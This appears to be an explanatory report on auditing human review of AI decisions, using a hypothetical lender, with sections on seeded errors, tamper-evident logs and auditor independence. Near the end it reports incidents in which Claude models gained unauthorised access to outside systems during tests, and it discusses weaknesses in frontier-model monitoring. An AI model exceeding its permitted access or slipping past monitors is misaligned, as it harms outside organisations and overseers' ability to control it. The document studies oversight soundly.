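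The experts can be wrong too. The auditor should have two of them judge some of the files separately, and a third settle any disagreements. If two experts disagree on 6% of the files, much of the 8% may be differences of judgement rather than errors by the model.

Some questions have no agreed answer to score reviewers against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that reviewers under the Act are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. In hiring, EU discrimination law depends heavily on context and on judges' intuition, so it is hard to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. An auditor can still report how often reviewers and experts disagreed about fairness, but should not count every disagreement as a missed error.

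The method gives a new person access to applicants' financial records, so the lender needs a lawful basis for sharing them. The lender should also reconsider the wrong refusals that the experts find. It would then know from the estimate that it had probably refused more than 700 other people wrongly, but not who they were, and would have to decide whether to recheck all the files.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output

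A lender can also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's output, then let them change it. Suppose an officer judges 40 files that the model has wrongly refused and at first wants to approve 30 of them. After seeing the refusals, the officer approves only six. The catch rate falls from 75% to 15%, so the officer can recognise most of the errors but defers to the model. If the officer had wanted to approve only six from the start, the remedy would be better training or clearer files.

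In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice affected their judgements, particularly when they received it before making up their own minds.

The lender would have to change its process to use this method, because its reviewers receive only refusals and so know what the model decided before they open a file. They would need a mixture of approvals and refusals with the labels removed. Reading the extra files would take up most of the time the lender saves by using the model. Busy reviewers might also enter a placeholder as their first judgement. In urgent medical work, hiding a correct warning for even a few minutes could harm a patient, so it is safer to run this test on past cases.

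### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to test whether reviewers notice it. The lender could take 60 applications that clearly meet its rules, mark them as refused and add them to the queue. If reviewers overrode nine of these refusals, the catch rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 26%. Because the lender knows the right answers, seeding errors takes much less expert time than looking for natural ones.

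The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends on how obvious the errors are. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some deliberately wrong ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The lender's reviewers might notice a missing salary but not a slightly misread one, so the auditor should plant errors of several sizes and report the catch rate for each size.

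The experts in the *EduPanel* test also often disagreed with a wrong AI rating but did not change their own. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right. An auditor should therefore count a seeded error as caught only if the reviewer changed the outcome.

Seeding also tests reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about scientific analyses seeded with errors such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test. Reviewers who learn to look for those errors may still miss new kinds. At the lender, blind second review of real cases would cover errors that nobody thought to plant.

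The main ethical risk is that a planted refusal reaches a real applicant. The lender should use fictional applicants or copies of old files, and set the software not to send letters for them. It should tell reviewers that tests take place, without saying which files are tests, and agree beforehand whether managers can use the results to discipline anyone. Frequent tests can make reviewers more alert, which is partly why Ghanem recommends seeding, but reviewers will probably catch a higher share of errors in a week full of planted ones than in an ordinary week.

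Companies that build the most capable AI models could use the same method. They rely mostly on AI monitors to check the work of AI agents and pass possible problems to human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. It reports that nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers.

### Comparing reviewers and periods

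The cheapest method uses records the lender already has. If software assigns refusals to officers at random, differences in the cases cannot explain large differences in the officers' override rates. An officer who overrides 4% of refusals and a colleague who overrides 0.1% are applying different standards, but the auditor must have files rechecked to find out whose standard is better.

The officer who agreed with all 400 refusals may be no worse than the rest of the team, because 400 cases is a small sample when correct overrides are rare. If the model is wrong 8% of the time, an officer who catches 5% of its errors makes a correct override about once in 250 cases, and has a one in five chance of making none in 400.

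Tracking the override rate over time is more informative when the auditor knows that the model has changed. If the model's error rate rose from 4% to 8% after an update and the override rate stayed at 0.5%, the reviewers did not respond to the increase. A falling override rate on its own could mean a better model, tired reviewers or a manager who discourages overrides.

Comparing individual officers' override rates is also a form of staff surveillance. If managers publish a league table, officers may aim for the average override rate instead of the right decision. The auditor can reduce this risk by reporting results for the team and showing individual results only to the people responsible for training.

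### Experiments on human review

In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), reviewers intervened often but made the results slightly worse. The researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American students had ranked in a maths test, using a short profile of each student. Participants also received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources were almost equally accurate. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged and allowed the other 184 to adjust it.

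A high override rate does not prove that human review is good. Participants who could adjust the predictions changed 63% of them, but the resulting predictions were wrong by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the unchanged ones. Participants changed 60% of the predictions with large errors and 64% of the others, and when they did change one with a large error, they adjusted it by less than they adjusted the others.

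The loss of accuracy was small, and most participants were students with no experience with the task. They had the same information as the model and received no feedback. A loan officer who can call an applicant has a better chance of finding something the model missed.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experimental studies in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people.

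An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. The effects varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

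The lender cannot predict its catch rate from these averages, because many of the experiments had people and AI do a task together rather than having a person check finished decisions. But the averages do show that the lender needs a comparison with the model alone. If its officers are less accurate than the model, giving them more power to override it could increase errors. If they are more accurate on certain cases, such as self-employed applicants, the lender should send them those cases. In the 2026 analysis, results tended to be better when people and AI divided the work, though the researchers caution that the division may not have caused the improvement.

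### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

Organisations often rely on human review to catch discrimination by an AI system. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the hiring experiment mentioned earlier, in which people chose evenly between races on their own but followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States screened résumés across 1,526 usable trials. In each trial, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified.

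The 90% figure comes from trials in which a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs. When it recommended only non-White candidates for those jobs, participants favoured White candidates 9% of the time. When its recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor.

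People probably defer to the AI less when the stakes are real than they did in the experiment. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. But closely matched candidates are common in hiring, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time has no obvious way to notice the pattern.

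In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some received advice from an AI that ignored sex and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

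The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without advice, they had favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. They did not follow the advice closely, and they overrode even the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. A high override rate can therefore partly reflect the reviewers' own discrimination.

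Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could look at a list of candidates recommended by AI before searching the database themselves. In vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the impact ratio for women compared with men was 0.71 for the AI's top candidates and 0.79 for those they contacted from the list. It was 0.85 for all the candidates they contacted, including those they found by searching.

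The recruiters therefore reduced the AI's gender gap but did not close it. They could not see candidates' names, photographs or sex, so they may not have been trying to correct it. When they ignored the list altogether, the ratio was 0.81, but they chose when to do that, and those vacancies may have been different from the others. The study also does not show whether the recruiters contacted better candidates, because Jobindex does not know whom employers hired.

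The lender can look for the same effects by calculating its reviewers' catch rate for each group. Suppose groups A and B each had 400 of the 800 wrong refusals, and reviewers corrected 32 in group A and eight in group B. The catch rates are 8% for group A and 2% for group B. The model made the same number of mistakes in each group, but the review helped four times as many people in group A, a difference that the overall catch rate of 5% would not show.

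### Ben Green's critique and the case for oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this. In Green's view, these policies therefore make it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms without fixing them, and allow agencies and vendors to shift the blame for harm onto the junior staff who approve the outputs.

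The lender could truthfully tell a regulator that a trained person checks every refusal. This might persuade the regulator to accept a model that is wrong 8% of the time, even though the review reduces the error rate only to 7.7%. If a wrongly refused applicant complained, the lender could blame the officer who signed off the refusal, even if that officer had only five minutes for each file.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency must justify in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The proposal would not remove people from decisions or ban algorithms altogether, but some algorithms would be rejected, because Green holds that an untrustworthy algorithm should not be used even with a human reviewer.

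Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but argue that good design can make it effective. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which an organisation can measure. They also list what reviewers need in order to notice a problem and act on it. An auditor can use this list to investigate why the lender's team missed 760 errors.

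| What reviewers need | How the lender could fail to provide it |
|---|---|
| Relevant information is available | The screen leaves out the applicant's payslips |
| They can detect it | The payslips are on the last of 12 tabs |
| They can interpret it | Nobody has taught them to assess self-employed income |
| They have the authority, skill and willingness to act | An override needs a manager's signature |
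| Acting is feasible | They have five minutes for a file that takes 20 |

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for auditors and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, completing the template revealed that two people shared responsibility for oversight in a way that might lead each to rely on the other. These trials documented how oversight would work but did not measure whether it reduced harm, so they only partly answer Green. The Danish recruiters' work provides better evidence that reviewers can improve an AI system's results.

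Organisations can also set a target for the AI system and its human reviewers together, then test whether they meet it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' medical records. On their own, two of the systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To reach a target of 76% with human help, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The method requires a model of the human reviewers, so an organisation that assumed its reviewers caught every error would get a misleadingly good result.

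Green's demand for evidence before adoption is compatible with the test that Gaube and colleagues propose, and the lender would currently satisfy neither. Until the lender shows that its reviewers catch a much larger share of errors, an auditor should give their review very little weight as a safeguard. Improving the model may also be easier than improving the reviewers. If the lender halved the model's error rate to 4%, it would wrongly refuse about 380 people instead of 760, even if reviewers still caught only 5% of the errors. To get the same result with the existing model, reviewers would have to catch more than half of the errors.

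## Who made the records, what they cover and who could have altered them

Almost everything the auditor knows about the lender's reviews comes from the lender's own software and staff. Before relying on a record, the auditor has to ask whether someone could have changed it, whether it covers all the cases, and who chose what the auditor saw. A record can pass on one of these points and fail on another. The lender could provide an unaltered review log that omits 600 refusals, or a complete log in which a manager has changed the late review times. It could also keep complete, accurate records but show the auditor only the 59 tidiest files.

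### Grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 by who could alter them without leaving a trace. They designed the grades for AI agents, which take actions with little supervision. They consider a conventional audit sufficient for a model that only scores applications and leaves the decision to a person. The grades are still useful at the lender because its managers have the same opportunity to edit a log as an agent's operator.

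A grade 0 record is the system's own account, such as a monthly report that an agent writes about its errors. The human equivalent is a vendor's statement about its own product, like the declarations Ontario's scribe vendors made. A grade 1 record is a log that the AI system cannot edit but the company running it can. At grade 2, the company signs each record and gives a fingerprint of the log to an outside witness.

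Grade 3 requires attested hardware, a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. The chip measures the program loaded into that area and signs the measurement with a protected key. An auditor can compare the measurement with that of the published program and confirm that it produced the records.

| Tampering | Grade 0: own account | Grade 1: company's log | Grade 2: witnessed log | Grade 3: attested hardware |
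|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system edits its record | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The operator or host rewrites the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable |
| The AI provider rewrites the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable |
| The AI provider invents the record from the start | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable |
| Someone breaks the security of the chip itself | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

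An audit has the same grade as the weakest record it depends on. If the lender's scores came from attested hardware but its review log was stored in an ordinary database, the evidence about human review would be grade 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of grade 2 for high-risk uses.

Attestation shows which program ran on a sealed processor, but it doesn't show whether the model is biased.

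### How a hash-chained log reveals later changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same code. Comparing these codes is a much better check for changes than comparing file sizes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements of 298 web pages whose content changed between two readings, and 294 of the pages were exactly as long as before.

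The lender could use hashes to protect its review log in four steps:

1. When a reviewer finishes a case, the software writes an entry with the application number, the reviewer's name and the time.
2. The software calculates a hash from the new entry and the previous hash together, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.
3. Every evening, the software sends the latest hash to an outside witness, such as a time-stamping service, which stores it with the date.
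4. At the audit, the auditor recalculates the hashes from the log and compares them with the witness's copies.

A toy version with three-digit codes shows how a change spreads. Each code is three times the previous code plus the review time, cut to the last three digits. The first code uses zero as the previous code.

| Entry | Original time | Code | Altered time | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0930 | 930 | 0930 | 930 |
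| 2 | 1430 | 220 | 1330 | 120 |
| 3 | 1515 | 175 | 1515 | 875 |

Suppose the letter for the second case went out at 2 pm, and a manager later changes the review time from 2:30 pm to 1:30 pm so that the review appears to have come before the letter. The final code changes from 175 to 875. The manager can recalculate every code to make the log consistent, but the witness already holds 175. In the toy version, the manager could also adjust another entry until the final code was 175 again, but a real hash function makes that practically impossible.

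Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol uses a tree of hashes instead of a single chain. With a tree, the auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to a log of 6,000 by checking about 13 hashes, without reading the other applicants' entries.

### What the log cannot reveal

If a refusal bypasses the review software, the log has no entry for it and the hash chain remains unbroken, so the auditor still has to match the log against the refusal letters. The chain also doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when it was made. If a reviewer clicks "reviewed" without opening the file, the hashes show only that nobody changed the entry afterwards.

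If the lender sends only one hash each evening, the hashes won't reveal that a manager edited one of that day's entries at 4 pm, so the lender should send them more often if same-day changes matter. When the hashes do not match, the auditor knows that something changed and can find the first day affected, but needs a backup copy to learn what the entry originally said.

Deleting an entry also breaks the chain, which is a problem if an applicant has a legal right to have personal data erased. The lender can keep the personal data in a separate file and put only its hash in the chain, adding a random number to the data before hashing so that nobody can guess the data by trying likely values.

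### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the developer and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act lists minimum contents, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for credit scoring.

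Under Article 19, developers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. The duties in both articles are among those postponed.

Neither article requires a log that reveals tampering, so the lender could comply with a grade 1 log. The retention period also matters, because the witness's hashes are of little use once the lender has deleted the entries they came from.

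### Declaring what a record covers

Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose that every important record state its scope: whether the process that produced it finished, which population it came from, and what it excludes and why. If a record does not state its scope, the auditor may use it only for conclusions about what it records.

In one measured example, a provider of verification software took 4,734 readings of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of the addresses because it might have read only part of them. In 74 cases the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit, and in the other eight the content grew past the limit after decompression. A hash of a cut-off page is correct, and attested hardware could sign it, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page.

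For the lender's review log, a scope statement might read: "The export completed. The lender sent 6,000 refusals between 1 January and 31 December. The log has no entry for 600 of them, and the reason is unknown." Placed at the top of the log, this would tell readers that the 5,400 entries don't cover all of the year's refusals.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a larger example. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. To save time, it used an AI agent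 for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts.

Anthropic discovered the missing set in August while assembling records for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to read. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

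A tamper-proof log would not have prevented the first mistake, because nobody had altered the transcripts. The second search is far better evidence because it covers much more, but its clean result depends on whether the first scan flagged the right 1.9% and whether Claude recognised misconduct by Claude.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the auditee for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor's independence on two scales. The first covers who controls the auditor. The second applies when the auditor uses AI, and covers what that AI has in common with the system it checks.

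| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people or system under audit | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools |
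| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and guarantees access | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, one of which is for evidence. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get grade 0 if it used the auditee's own model to check the auditee's account.

The control scale is crude in the middle. The internal auditors that Gomez and colleagues describe report straight to the board. This different reporting line means they do not fit grade 1, but they are not a separate organisation either. Most outside auditors of algorithms are at grade 2. New York's hiring law bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it lets the employer choose and pay the auditor.

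Official guidance can be even vaguer. The UK's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published for public bodies in September 2026, calls for testers who are independent of the project team. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the toolkit does not specify how independent they must be, so a department could comply even if its testers used the same model as the system they were testing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and the AI industry. They also recommend standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping around for the most favourable auditor. They want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms.

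Who pays the auditor matters less if the auditor chooses the evidence, so the lender's contract with its auditor should require the auditor to draw the sample. New York's employers, by contrast, could influence whether an audit used data from their own applicants, pooled data or invented data.

### AI auditors that make the same mistakes

Suppose the lender has a language model read applicants' letters, and an auditor uses a second AI system to recheck the recommendations. If both systems come from the same model family, they may misread the same letters. To find out, the auditor plants errors in 200 cases. Each system misses 20 of them, or 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would miss about two of the same cases (10% of 10% of 200), but they miss 11 of the same cases.

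For two systems that each miss a share *p* of errors, with a correlation *r* between their misses,

share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here 11/200 = 0.055 = 0.01 + *r* × 0.09, so *r* = 0.5. The second system caught only nine of the 20 errors the first one missed, whereas an unrelated system would have caught about 18.

Adding more systems of the same kind does not help much. The average of *n* independent opinions has a variance of *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of one opinion. If every pair of opinions has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The number of independent opinions that would give the same variance is therefore

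effective opinions = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| AI auditors | Effective opinions, *r* = 0.1 | Effective opinions, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so when the correlation is 0.5, any number of AI auditors is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

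This is a model, not a measurement of real audits. It assumes the same correlation between every pair of auditors, and nobody has established the correlation for AI auditors in general. In the closest measurement Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, but the judges were scoring text, not auditing a company.

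The panel also suggests that buying from different vendors is only a partial remedy. Software engineers found something similar decades ago, when 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some cases are hard for everyone.

Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled several kinds of audit. An outside firm that used the auditee's own model family, with a witnessed log, would find and report 8.9% of the faults the audited system had missed, for the type of fault it was worst at finding. An internal team with unrelated technology and attested records would find and report 51.6%. Both figures depend on assumed values, and the researchers stress that different assumptions would change the magnitudes. Still, the comparison is a reason to ask what software an outside firm uses before treating it as independent.

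An auditor can do many checks without AI. A short program can compare 6,000 review times with 6,000 letter times, and it does not share a language model's blind spots. Its results can still be wrong if the data has an error, such as a truncated export.

### How much the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see the outputs. The auditor can then test whether changing only a name changes the output, but cannot see what data the developer used to train the model or whether the live system uses the same version. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings. Neither kind of access shows whether a loan officer read a file. The auditor needs logs, documents and interviews for that.

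An auditor who can read every line of an editable log still has grade 1 evidence, because greater access does not make the records harder to alter.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to companies that build the most capable models to include training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. How much access auditors get would depend on which of four assurance levels the audit aims for. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all such companies and says the leading ones should soon move to the second. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company instead of one system.

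Outside evaluators may still depend heavily on the company whose model they assess. In September, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was not paid. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit, and METR approved the final text.

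### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic periodically publishes a report in which it argues that catastrophic risk from its models is low. Part of its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably keep lesser problems from causing a catastrophe. ai.rud.is (2026) points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* that the company had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

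METR published its review of that part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

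The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could not have discovered this, even if every sentence in it was true. The omission also affected an important part of the argument, because monitoring is one of the safeguards meant to work if a model is misaligned. If the conclusion rests mostly on models' limited capabilities, it will weaken as models become more capable, and the safeguards will matter more.

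Jurkovic and colleagues saw only what Anthropic had put in its internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review. It redacted nothing, and METR says it made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

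Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. On 5 November, METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

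The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of this access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgement, which they cannot check.

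Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to deserve that reliance. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. It has about 35 employees and says that some of them have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access to its models at any time.

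The last objection is the most serious, because an auditor whose access depends on goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. METR was willing to call the company's evidence inadequate, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. But METR would still fall short of Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade, which requires access that the auditee cannot take away.

### Why companies limit access

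Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It described its redactions in November as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Both reasons are legitimate, but outsiders cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for one of them or to hide something embarrassing.

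The lender has similar reasons. Applicants' files contain payslips and medical explanations for missed payments, and the model's developer will want to protect its design. Time is also a limit, since one expert would need about a year to reread all 6,000 refusals.

Most of these concerns justify limits on how the auditor sees the evidence, but few justify withholding it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public could read a summary while the board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full report. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would need to know which model wrote the summary and what it left out.

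Whatever the arrangement, the auditor should list every request the auditee refused, its reason for refusing, and whether the missing evidence could change the conclusion.

### Duties to hire an outside auditor

In 2026, governments began pressing the largest AI developers to accept outside auditors. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

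According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

None of this applies to the lender, which uses AI but doesn't develop it. Even when the EU's postponed rules take effect, the developer of a credit-scoring system will be able to assess its own compliance without an outside body. For now, the lender's customers will get an independent audit only if the lender, its bank supervisor or a court decides there should be one.
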